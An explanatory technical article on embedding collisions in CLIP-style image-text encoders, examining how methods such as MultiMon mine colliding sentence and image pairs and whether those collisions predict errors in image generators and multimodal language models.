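# Mining embedding collisions in image-text encoders to predict failures of the systems built on them

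## What is an embedding collision, and why might it cause errors elsewhere?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the input's embedding. An embedding collision is a pair of inputs that differ in meaning but have nearly the same embedding. For example, the text half of CLIP, a widely used encoder of images and texts, gives nearly the same embedding to "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". The image half does the same with a photograph of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right.

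The cups example comes from *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023), which introduced MultiMon, a program that searches collections of sentences for collisions, or "erroneous agreements" as the paper calls them. The dogs example comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which extended the search to images and introduced the term "CLIP-blind pair" for two clearly different images that CLIP embeds alike. Both papers used collisions to predict the failures of other systems. Many image generators take the output of CLIP's text encoder as their input, and many multimodal language models (language models that also accept images and answer questions about them) take the output of its image encoder. If an image generator receives nearly the same numbers for few cups and for many, it has little information about how many to draw.

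### How CLIP learns its embeddings

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. Both produce embeddings with the same number of entries, so an image and a text can be compared directly. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

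Training is contrastive: the encoders learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. At each step the procedure takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Radford and colleagues set N to 32,768, which gives about a billion similarities per batch, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. Writing s(i, j) for the similarity of image i to caption j, the loss for image i, the quantity that training reduces, is

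loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A second term does the same for each caption against all images. The loss falls when an image moves closer to its own caption and away from the others, which serve as "negatives".

The encoders can make this loss small without capturing everything in the image, because they only have to score the true caption well above the other captions in the batch, most of which describe something else entirely. Suppose, for example, that a photograph of a table with a few cups has similarity 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of the 32,767 others, with τ at 0.01. The loss is then about 0.00007, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If one of the other captions is replaced with "a table with many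 cups", and the encoders give it the same similarity as the true caption, the loss rises to about 0.69, some ten thousand times as much. Only the second batch gives the encoders a substantial training signal to separate "few" from "many".

Such batches are rare. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* that standard CLIP training draws its pairs at random. The loss gives similar negatives more weight, but only if they happen to be in the batch. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCLIP*, counted how many captions could supply a close contrast. Among 10 million web captions, 333 mention a man and a newspaper, and 6 of those also have a word that separates a real man from a statue. Another 219 mention a bear and a river, and 2 of those also specify whether the bear is inside or outside the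 river. In a training set of that size, two given captions would share a batch of 32,768 about once in 300 passes through the data. Keyword counts miss captions that make the same distinction in other words ("a bear wading"), so the true figures are somewhat higher, but still too low to make the contrast common. Longer captions do not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues report that CLIP models got worse when detailed machine-written captions entirely replaced the original ones.

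There is also direct evidence that a model can do well at matching while ignoring word order, which is all that distinguishes "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image collections and had existing models match the scrambled captions to the images. Most models lost only a little accuracy.

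They then continued training CLIP with different negatives, adding to its batches very similar images, and captions in which nouns, adjectives or verb phrases had been swapped. Accuracy at picking the true caption from five orderings of its words rose from 46% to 86%, where guessing gives 20%. Accuracy at identifying which property belongs to which object rose from 62% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. The added captions resemble the wrong options in these tests, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Even so, the same network became far more sensitive to word order after this training, which suggests that its earlier errors came from how it was trained rather than from the encoder's design.

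Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, give the theory behind this. They studied encoders that learn from images alone, with a loss of the same form. Under simplifying assumptions (features that vary independently and uniformly, and an unlimited supply of negatives), they proved that, for any one feature of the input, one encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while discarding it and another can reach the same loss while preserving it. In their experiments with artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, encoders with a lower loss represented colour better, and shape and texture worse. Training with harder negatives improved shape and texture but worsened colour. Contrastive training therefore permits collisions, but the theorem does not identify which details a particular CLIP model has dropped, so researchers have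 to search for them.

### Pooled embeddings, tokens and patches

Developers reuse both of CLIP's encoders. The image generator Stable Diffusion contains a fixed, pretrained CLIP text encoder, whose output guides the network that produces the image, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, a multimodal language model built by connecting CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model through a single trained matrix. The image encoder was left unchanged throughout training.

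Newer systems continue this practice. Google's Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 process images with SigLIP, an encoder trained like CLIP but with a modified loss, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares image encoders for these models, and SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, takes the top places.

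However, these systems mostly use encoder outputs other than the vector that CLIP's training compares. A text encoder first produces a vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). To get a single vector for the whole text, Radford and colleagues take the vector at the end-of-text marker and pass it through a linear map. The result is called the pooled embedding, and it is the only text vector used in the cosine similarity. The image encoder also produces a pooled embedding for the whole picture, along with a separate vector for each small square of the picture, called a patch token.

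Stable Diffusion v1 uses the non-pooled output of its text encoder, according to its model card. The later SDXL joins the token vectors of two CLIP text encoders and also uses the pooled embedding of the larger one (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023). The same paper's comparison with Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 lists no pooled text embedding for the older models. For each prompt, SDXL's network receives 77 token vectors of 2,048 numbers each and one pooled vector of 1,280 numbers (*Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models*, 2025).

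LLaVA passes its language model a grid of 576 patch vectors per image, and each vector becomes one "visual token" in the model's input, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains. Gemma 3's encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors per image. Gemma 3 then averages these in blocks of 16, so its language model receives 256.

A search that assigns one similarity to each pair of inputs compares their pooled embeddings, one vector per input. Stable Diffusion instead receives a sequence of vectors, including one at the word "few" for the first cup sentence and one at "many" for the second. Nearly equal pooled embeddings do not guarantee that these two vectors are nearly equal, so a collision is indirect evidence about what most downstream systems receive.

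### From a collision to a predicted error

The argument that a collision predicts an error has three premises:

1. The encoder gives nearly the same output for both inputs.
2. The inputs really differ, in a way that calls for different results.
3. The downstream system receives the input only through that encoder.

If all three hold, the downstream system should produce much the same result for both inputs. One result cannot be right for both, so the system should be wrong on at least one. Tong and colleagues use this argument to search a large corpus without running a generator, since comparing CLIP embeddings takes much less compute than generating an image, a video or a three-dimensional scene for every candidate sentence. *Eyes Wide Shut?* applies the same reasoning to multimodal language models and hypothesizes that limits in a pretrained vision encoder may carry over to the models that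 adopt it.

The first premise is weakest at the word "nearly." *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) stresses that mined pairs are only similar, unlike exact collisions. A network can learn to amplify a small difference between its inputs. If two inputs instead reached a system as identical data, its outputs would be identical too, and the error could be proved. How small a difference a given cosine value represents is a separate question. The premise must also hold for the output that the downstream system actually uses, so the gap between pooled embeddings and token vectors matters here too.

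CLIP alone can't establish whether two inputs really differ, since an encoder is right to give "a sofa" and "a couch" nearly the same embedding. Tong and colleagues therefore keep a pair only if its embeddings are far enough apart in a reference encoder, a second network trained independently of CLIP. They use a text-only model, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* uses a vision-only one. Even a real difference may be irrelevant to the task. Two photographs of a dog facing left, one in sunshine and one in rain, differ a good deal, but the difference doesn't matter if the question is which way the dog is facing.

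Whether the third premise holds depends on how the developers built the system. It fits Stable Diffusion v1 and LLaVA well, since both contain CLIP encoders that their developers froze, so a collision in the public encoder is also a collision inside the system. It fits SDXL less well, because a pair that collides in one of its two text encoders may still differ in the other. If developers keep training the encoder with the rest of the system, the collision may disappear. Some recent models have no pretrained image encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes one of these, Gemma 4 12B Unified, which feeds patches of raw pixels to the language model through a simple projection. The argument gives no reason to expect a CLIP collision to cause an error in such a model.

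### How to score a pair

To test the prediction on a multimodal language model, researchers ask it the same question about both images of a pair. The question has two answer options, and the correct one is different for each image. One example from *Eyes Wide Shut?* is "Is the dog facing left or right?" Individual accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which it answers correctly about both images.

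A model that flips a fair coin for every question has an individual accuracy of 50% and gets both members of a pair right 25% of the time, which is its pair accuracy. A model that cannot tell the two images apart and always gives the same answer to the same question also has an individual accuracy of 50%, because if it answers "left" for both dogs, it is right about one and wrong about the other. It never gets both right, so its pair accuracy is 0%.

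Most blind models fall between guessing at random and always giving the same answer. If a model answers "left" with probability p, whichever image it receives, it is right about the left-facing dog with probability p and about the right-facing dog with probability 1 − p. Its accuracy on individual images therefore averages 50% for any p, which doesn't reveal whether it prefers one answer. If the two answers are independent, the probability of getting both right is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half, 16% when p is 0.8, and 0% when p is 1. A blind model's expected pair score is therefore at most 25%, and any steady preference for one answer lowers it below the score expected from random guessing.

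*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) contains 352 questions about pairs of radiology images that collide in a medical version of CLIP. One of the models tested was LLaVA-Med, a medical model based on LLaVA. When its answer was taken to be the letter it assigned the highest probability, it answered 49.72% of the questions correctly but was never right about both images in a pair. It chose the same answer for both images in 175 of the 176 pairs, and in the remaining pair it got both answers wrong. Its answers therefore hardly depended on which image it received. These results don't show whether the encoder or the language model was at fault, because a language model that favours one letter regardless of the image would score the same even with a perfect encoder.

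A model can also score under 25% without being completely blind. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pair accuracy of 18.75% on the same questions, with 56.25% of individual answers correct. It gave the same answer to both images in 75% of pairs. In the other 25%, it got both answers right three times out of four, while a blind model would be expected to do so half the time.

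## How are colliding sentences found in a text corpus?

MultiMon first searches a corpus for pairs of sentences that collide in CLIP's text encoder. A language model then describes the patterns among the closest pairs, such as a failure to distinguish "few" from "many". Finally, a language model writes new pairs from each description, and MultiMon checks whether those collide too. Tong and colleagues call each description a systematic failure, meaning a pattern of errors that someone can put into words and use to produce new examples.

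### Mining the pairs

MultiMon's reference encoder is DistilRoBERTa, a small text-only model. MultiMon considers every pair of sentences in the corpus and keeps those whose cosine similarity in DistilRoBERTa is below 0.7. From these, it returns the 150 pairs with the highest similarity in CLIP.

Tong and colleagues deliberately set the 0.7 limit low to remove paraphrases, such as "a child on a bicycle" and "a kid riding a bike". They acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings also score above the limit, so the search misses them. They chose 150 pairs because that was how many fitted into the language model's prompt.

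The search covered two corpora: SNLI, a collection of short sentences used to test whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, and MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. The COCO captions alone form 190 billion pairs. If each embedding has 768 numbers, comparing every pair takes about 150 trillion multiplications, which one modern graphics processor can finish in minutes. By comparison, some of the generators in the same study needed more than a minute to produce a single output.

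### How many collisions a corpus contains

Tong and colleagues found 33,922 colliding pairs among 157,351 SNLI sentences and 2,131,440 among 616,767 COCO captions. A corpus of N sentences contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the rates are:

- SNLI: 33,922 out of 12.4 billion pairs, or 2.7 per million
- COCO: 2,131,440 out of 190.2 billion pairs, or 11.2 per million

If a fraction p of all sentence pairs collides, the expected number of collisions in a corpus of N sentences is p × N(N − 1)/2. This number grows roughly with the square of the corpus size, so twice as many sentences of the same kind give about four times as many collisions. COCO has 3.9 times as many sentences as SNLI and therefore 15 times as many pairs, but it produced 63 times as many collisions because its collision rate is about four times as high.

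Part of that higher rate may be harmless. Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, lists COCO's captions in groups of five, one group for each picture. About 1.2 million of the possible pairs therefore describe the same picture, and their embeddings in CLIP should arguably be similar. Tong and colleagues don't mention removing these pairs. But even if the count included all of them, some 900,000 collisions between captions of different pictures would remain.

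A larger problem with the counts is that the paper doesn't give the CLIP similarity cutoff used for them. There must have been one, because most pairs of unrelated sentences would pass the DistilRoBERTa test alone, which would yield billions of pairs. But the pseudocode contains only the DistilRoBERTa test, and the five settings described for the program's code, which Tong, Jones and Steinhardt released under the title *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Models with Language Models*, don't include a CLIP cutoff either. They later applied a cutoff of 0.88 to new pairs, but it is unclear whether they used it here. The two rates are comparable with each other if both used the same cutoff, but they don't establish how common collisions are in general.

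Corpus size also affects which pairs reach the language model. The top 150 pairs are 0.4% of SNLI's collisions but only 0.007% of COCO's, so the examples from a larger corpus are more extreme. A larger corpus also contains more true duplicates. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measured how close each document in a text corpus is to its nearest neighbour, and found that the rate of near-duplicates rises predictably with corpus size at first and then much faster. A search through a very large corpus therefore depends heavily on the reference encoder to remove pairs that mean the same thing.

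### Naming the patterns and writing new pairs

Tong and colleagues gave three language models the mined pairs, described as sentences that an embedding model "encodes very similarly", and asked for general types of failure. They asked for differences that matter visually, described specifically enough that someone could reliably produce more examples. They prompted each model three times and pooled its answers. Across both corpora, GPT-4 named 14 systematic failures, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. "Temporal differences" came only from the COCO pairs, and "numerical differences" only from the SNLI pairs.

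GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs for each description, in two batches of 41. A pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88, a cutoff Tong and colleagues took from a study of generated images. The table gives the results for GPT-4's 14 descriptions.

| Systematic failure | What differs between the sentences | Mean CLIP similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | stopping / not stopping | 0.952 | 100% |
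| Quantifiers | many apples / few apples | 0.950 | 98.7% |
| Temporal differences | getting married / about to get married | 0.924 | 96.2% |
| Semantic roles | a lion hunting a gazelle / the reverse | 0.928 | 91.5% |
| Absence or presence | with clouds / without clouds | 0.933 | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | on top of a car / underneath a car | 0.930 | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | nuance or connotation | 0.917 | 86.6% |
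| Numerical differences | two children / four children | 0.906 | 72.0% |
| Near-synonyms | words with similar meanings | 0.887 | 65.9% |
| Intensity | light rain / heavy downpour | 0.887 | 62.5% |
| Subject identity | man / woman, adult / child | 0.875 | 62.2% |
| Action or state | driving / parked | 0.854 | 41.5% |
| Attribute differences | colour, size and similar properties | 0.823 | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | two senses of one word | 0.758 | 1.2% |

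The average success rate is 71%. Eleven of the 14 descriptions succeed more than half the time, although the figure in the paper's introduction is twelve. Most of the patterns with the highest rates need a change of only a word or two. Homonym pairs almost never collide, possibly because two sentences that use one word in different senses usually differ in many other ways.

These rates depend on the language model that writes the pairs as well as on CLIP. When GPT-3.5 wrote pairs from GPT-4's description of the quantifier failure, none of them succeeded, compared with 98.7% of GPT-4's own. For temporal differences, the rate fell from 96.2% with GPT-4 to 4.2% with GPT-3.5. For homonyms, 51.1% of Claude's pairs succeeded, compared with 1.2% of GPT-4's. A low rate can therefore mean that the language model changed too much of the sentence or misread the description, even when CLIP has the weakness.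 The newer language models of 2026 might well get higher rates from the same descriptions.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether the corpus was necessary. Negation and word order were already well-known weaknesses of text encoders, so GPT-4 might have recalled them from its training data. When they gave it the naming prompt without any mined pairs, it named only two of the 14 failures, homonyms and subtle differences, and the new pairs succeeded 4.9% and 53.7% of the time, an average of 29.3%. This is good evidence that the mined pairs supplied most of the list, but weaker evidence that they improved the descriptions. For the same two failures, the descriptions GPT-4 wrote with the corpus averaged 44%, a much smaller advantage over 29.3% than the overall average of 71% would suggest.

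### Searching for failures in one application

A developer may care about only one use of a system, so MultiMon has a variant for self-driving cars. In this variant, GPT-3.5 judges whether the difference between two mined sentences is important for self-driving, and only the pairs it judges important go on to the naming step. GPT-4 found five systematic failures among these pairs. Negation, temporal differences and spatial relations each had a success rate of 100%, differences of degree ("slowly" and "very slowly") had 96.3%, and attributes of objects, such as pedestrian or cyclist, had 41.0%, for an average of 87.5%.

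Tong and colleagues also left the mining unchanged and added an instruction to the writing prompt. They gave GPT-4 the original 14 descriptions and asked for examples relevant to self-driving. It produced pairs such as a vehicle "approaching a stop sign" and one "ignoring a stop sign", and 74.6% of the pairs succeeded. For the game Pokémon Go, which came out after both corpora, 66.9% succeeded, so the descriptions also work for subjects that the corpora don't contain. GPT-3.5 judged 95.0% of the self-driving pairs and 82.5% of the Pokémon Go pairs relevant. This check is lenient for the variant that filters the mined pairs, because GPT-3.5 had already chosen which mined pairs to keep.

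### What the success rate measures

MultiMon selects pairs for high CLIP similarity and then scores the new pairs by CLIP similarity. The success rate therefore measures whether following a description produces more pairs that CLIP places close together. A description can do this perfectly and still lead to no errors in an image generator, so checking for those errors requires tests on generated images.

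The new pairs also aren't checked for a real difference in meaning. The 0.7 limit on DistilRoBERTa similarity applies only to the mined pairs, so a new pair can count as a success however similar its two sentences are by that measure. The problem is clearest for "near-synonyms", because a high similarity may be correct when two sentences differ only in words with similar meanings. The 65.9% success rate for this type would then include correct behaviour counted as failure. When people examined a sample of 100 new pairs, they marked about 9% as describing the same set of images, as "a nice house" and "a lovely house" do. The paper doesn't break the 9% down by type of failure, but near-synonyms probably account for more than their share.

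A fixed cutoff such as 0.88 is also stricter in some encoders than in others. In *Which Negatives Matter?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the text encoder of Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, to find each caption's nearest neighbour. In three collections of detailed captions, the average similarity between any two captions was 0.84, 0.85 and 0.88, and the average similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.92 to 0.94. By MultiMon's cutoff, an average pair from the third collection would be a borderline collision. Tong and colleagues also warn that the cutoff depends on the model.

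One remedy is to compare a suspicious pair with a harmless one in the same encoder. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) did this for two encoders that place sounds and texts in a shared space, comparing a negated query with its affirmative version and with a paraphrase that kept the negation. In both encoders, the affirmative version was at least as close to the query as the paraphrase was, with ratios of 1.07 and 1.05. This result doesn't depend on a cutoff, and it is more convincing evidence of an error than a high cosine, because the encoders placed the query closer to a sentence with the opposite meaning than to one with the same meaning.

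A method that doesn't use similarity also supports MultiMon's list. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained models to reconstruct a caption from its single text embedding. CLIP's embeddings fell short on relationships between objects, which attribute belongs to which object, counts and negation. Three of these four closely match patterns that GPT-4 named from the mined pairs and that had success rates of 72% or more.

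Even when two sentences have a high cosine similarity, their embeddings can still reflect the difference between them. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that the word "not" shifts a text embedding in models of CLIP's type by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. For two vectors of equal length, a difference of that size corresponds to a cosine of 0.952, which equals the mean similarity of MultiMon's negation pairs. The two sentences may also differ clearly in their token vectors. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a spatial relation remains fully identifiable in CLIP from the token vectors of the words that express it, but the vector at the end-of-text marker loses about half of this information, even for a single sentence.

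### Blind spots in the reference encoder

The reference encoder can make two kinds of error. If it places two sentences with different meanings close together, MultiMon discards a real collision. If it places two paraphrases far apart, MultiMon keeps a pair that CLIP correctly embeds alike.

Both are likely, because sentence encoders respond strongly to wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested nine configurations of sentence encoders on 80 pairs in which meaning and word overlap varied independently. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all nine scored at least 0.975 at separating pairs with similar wording from pairs with different wording, but between 0.44 and 0.815 at identifying whether the meaning was the same. In a separate test, an instruction to "withhold the study drug" and its reversal, "administer the study drug", had a cosine similarity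 of 0.96. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also notes that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get high similarities. With such an encoder as the reference, the 0.7 limit would remove the minimal pairs that make the cleanest collisions.

Moving the cutoff wouldn't solve this. In Frias's data, the best cutoff for pairs with similar wording differed from the best cutoff for pairs with different wording by a median of 0.26, so a single cutoff is too strict for small edits, too lenient for full rewrites, or both. The choice of encoder made more difference. With word overlap held constant, the two strongest encoders separated reversals from paraphrases with scores of 0.79 to 0.90. The test had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording in each of two tasks, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but their direction agrees with older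 findings on negation.

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of which differences a reference encoder can detect. Each of its 4,757 examples has two captions with the same meaning in different words, and a third that reuses most of the first caption's words but changes the meaning. An encoder passes if the two equivalent captions are closer to each other than either is to the third. An encoder that assigned similarities at random would pass a third of the time. The table compares CLIP with All-RoBERTa-large, a larger model related to MultiMon's reference encoder.

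| Change in the third caption | CLIP text encoder | All-RoBERTa-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 20% | 42% | 97% |
| Two attributes swapped | 33% | 45% | 93% |
| Relation replaced | 39% | 75% | 97% |
| Attribute replaced | 59% | 75% | 98% |
| Object replaced | 84% | 95% | 95% |

A reference encoder is useful where it succeeds and CLIP fails. Mining should therefore work best for relations, where the reference encoder outscores CLIP by 36 points. It should miss many collisions that involve swapped objects, because the reference encoder does only slightly better than chance on them. A larger reference encoder does not solve this problem. E5-Mistral, which has seven billion parameters, passed 33% of the swapped-object examples.

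The reference encoder's training may partly explain how negation and swapped roles reached the top of MultiMon's list. Sentence Transformers' *Paraphrase Data* lists two DistilRoBERTa models for comparing sentences. Both were trained on logical inference data, which include contradictory pairs, and the later one was also trained on COCO captions. Tong and colleagues don't specify which version they used. A model with this training may separate a sentence from its negation better than most, at least on text like that in COCO and the inference dataset SNLI. The same filter could perform worse on an unfamiliar corpus.

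MultiMon can miss some collisions because it needs only 150 good examples out of tens of thousands, but the misses bias the selection. A type of difference may be absent from the list of 14 because CLIP handles it well or because DistilRoBERTa has the same weakness.

### Mining newer text encoders

The procedure can also be applied to encoders other than CLIP. Tong and colleagues repeated it with T5, a text-only language model that some image generators use as their text encoder. GPT-4 named eight systematic failures, and the new pairs succeeded 77.3% of the time on average. Negation, homonyms and semantic roles appeared again. T5 also had two failures that did not show up in CLIP. It confused pronouns such as "he" and "they", and times of day such as sunrise and midnight. A list of failures mined from one encoder is therefore a partial guide to another, and a developer who changes encoders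 should mine again.

That matters more now that there are more encoders to choose from. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compares CLIP and T5 with language models such as Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 as the text encoder of an image generator. In its tests, these language models performed worse than T5 when only their last layer was used. To mine such a system for collisions, one would first have to decide which layers to compare and how to reduce them to a single vector per sentence, and different choices could produce different collisions.

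Recent work on these encoders has moved towards fixed tests. *GRAN-TED* (2025), for instance, introduces TED-6K, a text-only benchmark for quickly assessing the text encoders of image and video generators. Like mining, it does not require generating images. But a benchmark covers only the distinctions its designers thought to include, whereas searching a corpus can reveal ones nobody had listed, as the T5 search did with pronouns.

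## Do colliding sentences make image generators fail?

MultiMon's success rate only counts pairs that CLIP places close together, so Tong and colleagues ran a separate test on generated images. Generators drew at least one wrong image for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and for 20.5% of control pairs. Collisions in CLIP therefore predict errors well, but it is less clear that they cause them, because generators with other text encoders fail on many of the same sentences.

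### The human evaluation

The test used 100 of the pairs written from the descriptions of CLIP's failures. For the control group, Tong and colleagues repeated the procedure without searching for collisions. They had the language model look for patterns in random pairs of COCO captions and write 100 new pairs, such as "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall". If generators struggled with any sentence written by a language model, they would fail about equally often on both groups.

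Each pair went to one generator, picked at random from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 5.1. The generator drew one image for each sentence, which made 400 images. Two of the paper's authors labelled every image without knowing which group it came from. They saw the image next to both sentences and chose the first sentence, the second or "neither". A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its two images was labelled with the wrong sentence or "neither".

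One annotator labeling 100 pairs can't produce a figure of 20.5%, so the figures presumably combine both authors' labels. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, far less than the gap between the groups. The blinding may have been imperfect, since someone who worked on MultiMon could probably guess where "A gazelle hunting a lion" came from.

A pair counts as a failure unless both images are right. Like a blind model answering questions about pairs of images, a generator that can't tell two sentences apart should get both images right at most 25% of the time, so it should fail on at least 75% of pairs. The 80% failure rate is close to that. But a generator that registers "eleven birds" and then draws nine also fails, with a label of "neither". The paper combines the two kinds of error, so the 80% doesn't show how many failures come from confusing the sentences and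 how many from difficulty in drawing them.

The control group doesn't separate them either. MultiMon's pairs often depend on a count, a negation or a reversal of roles, and these may be hard to draw however well the encoder represents them. Small differences are also harder to label. An annotator could easily match a good image of "A park with some people" to "A park with many people". A stricter control would have used pairs that differ in the same ways but that CLIP embeds far apart.

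Pairs whose sentences mean the same thing are a smaller problem. About 9% of MultiMon's pairs describe the same images. Even if all of these were counted as failures, 71 of the remaining 91 pairs (78%) would still have failed.

### How 0.88 became the threshold

Tong and colleagues then grouped the pairs by CLIP similarity. The share of pairs that failed rose fairly steadily with similarity and jumped at 0.88, where it reached 65%. They used 0.88 as the cutoff for MultiMon's success rate. In the appendix, they apply the 65% to individual images instead of pairs. That would be a much higher error rate, since 88% of pairs would fail if 65% of images were wrong independently of one another.

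The cutoff comes from a few hundred images by four generators released in 2022 and 2023, and Tong and colleagues didn't check it on new pairs. Failures might also rise with similarity simply because negation is harder to draw than colour, since negation pairs have a mean CLIP similarity of 0.952 and attribute pairs 0.823. Comparing pairs within one type of failure would test this, but the paper doesn't break the results down that way.

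MultiMon's pairs also produced errors in video and 3D generators. Given the prompt "a wind turbine at rest", the video generator VideoFusion showed one spinning. The 3D generator Shap-E put eight chairs in a scene that called for four. These examples were chosen from incorrect outputs, and the paper gives no error rates for these generators, so the examples show that such errors occur but not how often.

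### Generators with other text encoders

If CLIP's text encoder causes these errors, a generator with a different encoder should make fewer of them. Tong and colleagues tested this with DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder. They used the 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper, including "an empty glass", "a woman proposing to a man" and "a birthday cake with 7 candles", and judged the results by hand. DeepFloyd failed on 70.8% and DALL-E 3 on 69.3%.

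With only 27 prompts, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 85%. The prompts were in the figures because they had already produced errors, and the paper reports no results for ordinary prompts on the two new generators for comparison. Some of the 30% that succeeded might also have succeeded on a second try with the original generators, since each image starts from different random noise.

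The search found two failures only in T5, confusion over pronouns and confusion over times of day. In the paper's examples, prompts based on these failures went wrong in DeepFloyd, which uses T5, but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which doesn't. This is more specific evidence that the encoder contributes to the errors, because a problem with image generation in general would probably affect both generators. However, the examples were hand-picked, and the two generators differ in many ways besides their encoders.

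Tong and colleagues offer one possible explanation for the failures common to both encoders, which is that different encoders' training data have the same gaps. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, looked for such a gap in LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions that developers often use to train public versions of CLIP. Only 0.7% of its captions contain a negation, and many of those negations have nothing to do with the picture. For example, the caption for a photograph of ribs includes "You will NOT fail with this technique." This gap could explain CLIP's trouble with negation but probably not T5's, because T5 learned from text alone, where negation is common.

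The other explanation is that negation and counting are hard for image generators whatever encoder they use. Generators also learn from captioned images, so a shortage of useful negations in captions would affect them directly. According to *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of such errors, early work attributed the trouble with negation to both sparse data and the generators' design.

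*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this kind for counting. Jeong and colleagues trained small generators on artificial scenes of one to ten identical spheres, with the required number as the only instruction. Ten possible instructions leave little room for ambiguous wording, yet counting was still unusually hard to learn from small training sets, though it became reliable with large enough ones. They also found that Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy at drawing a given number of objects correlates with how often that number appears in web captions.

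Recent generators have similar trouble with negation. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on eleven generator configurations. An image passed only if every named object was present, so a generator couldn't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. FLUX.2-klein-9B, from a family of generators that use large language models as text encoders, had the largest drop, from 72.8% to 29.0%. For 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out.

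These drops are striking because a negated statement is easier to satisfy by chance. Most colours are not red, so a generator that ignored the colour would usually pass "a non-red cup". This is probably why Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better on negated statements (44.1%) than on positive ones (36.1%). FLUX.2's text encoder is a language model, which is likely to represent "red" and "non-red" differently, so FLUX.2's errors probably arise after the text is encoded. *ORCA* (2026) similarly argues that composition errors persist in generators that add T5 to CLIP because the information is present but poorly aligned with what the image network needs.

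### Pooled embeddings and token sequences

Another objection is that MultiMon compares pooled embeddings, while Stable Diffusion receives a sequence of 77 vectors. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that CLIP's training concentrates on the vector at the end-of-text marker, but Stable Diffusion also uses all the others.

CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, which weakens this objection. Each vector depends only on its own token and those before it, so in "a cat chases a dog", the vector for "cat" would be the same whatever words followed it. The vectors from the end-of-text marker onwards depend on the whole sentence. Stable Diffusion fills the unused positions with more end-of-text tokens, so for "a man riding a bicycle", these vectors make up 71 of the 77.

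Several experiments show that the end-of-text vectors strongly influence the image. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion produces a similar image when it receives only a single end-of-text vector. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found that these vectors determine the overall shape, while the word vectors can still contribute attributes such as colour. *Magnet* (2024) removed the colour information from either an object's own word vector or the vectors at and after the end marker, and found that removing it from the end of the sequence significantly affected the attributes in the image.

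*Padding Tone* (2025) compared images generated from the end-of-text vector alone with images generated from the full sequence. In Stable Diffusion XL, the average CLIP score was 0.30 for the end-of-text vector and 0.34 for the full sequence. In Stable Diffusion 2, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33. A CLIP score uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt, so it is a poor test of the details that CLIP tends to miss. These results show that the end-of-text vector conveys the general content of a scene, but they can't show whether a detail such as "few" reaches the generator by some other route.

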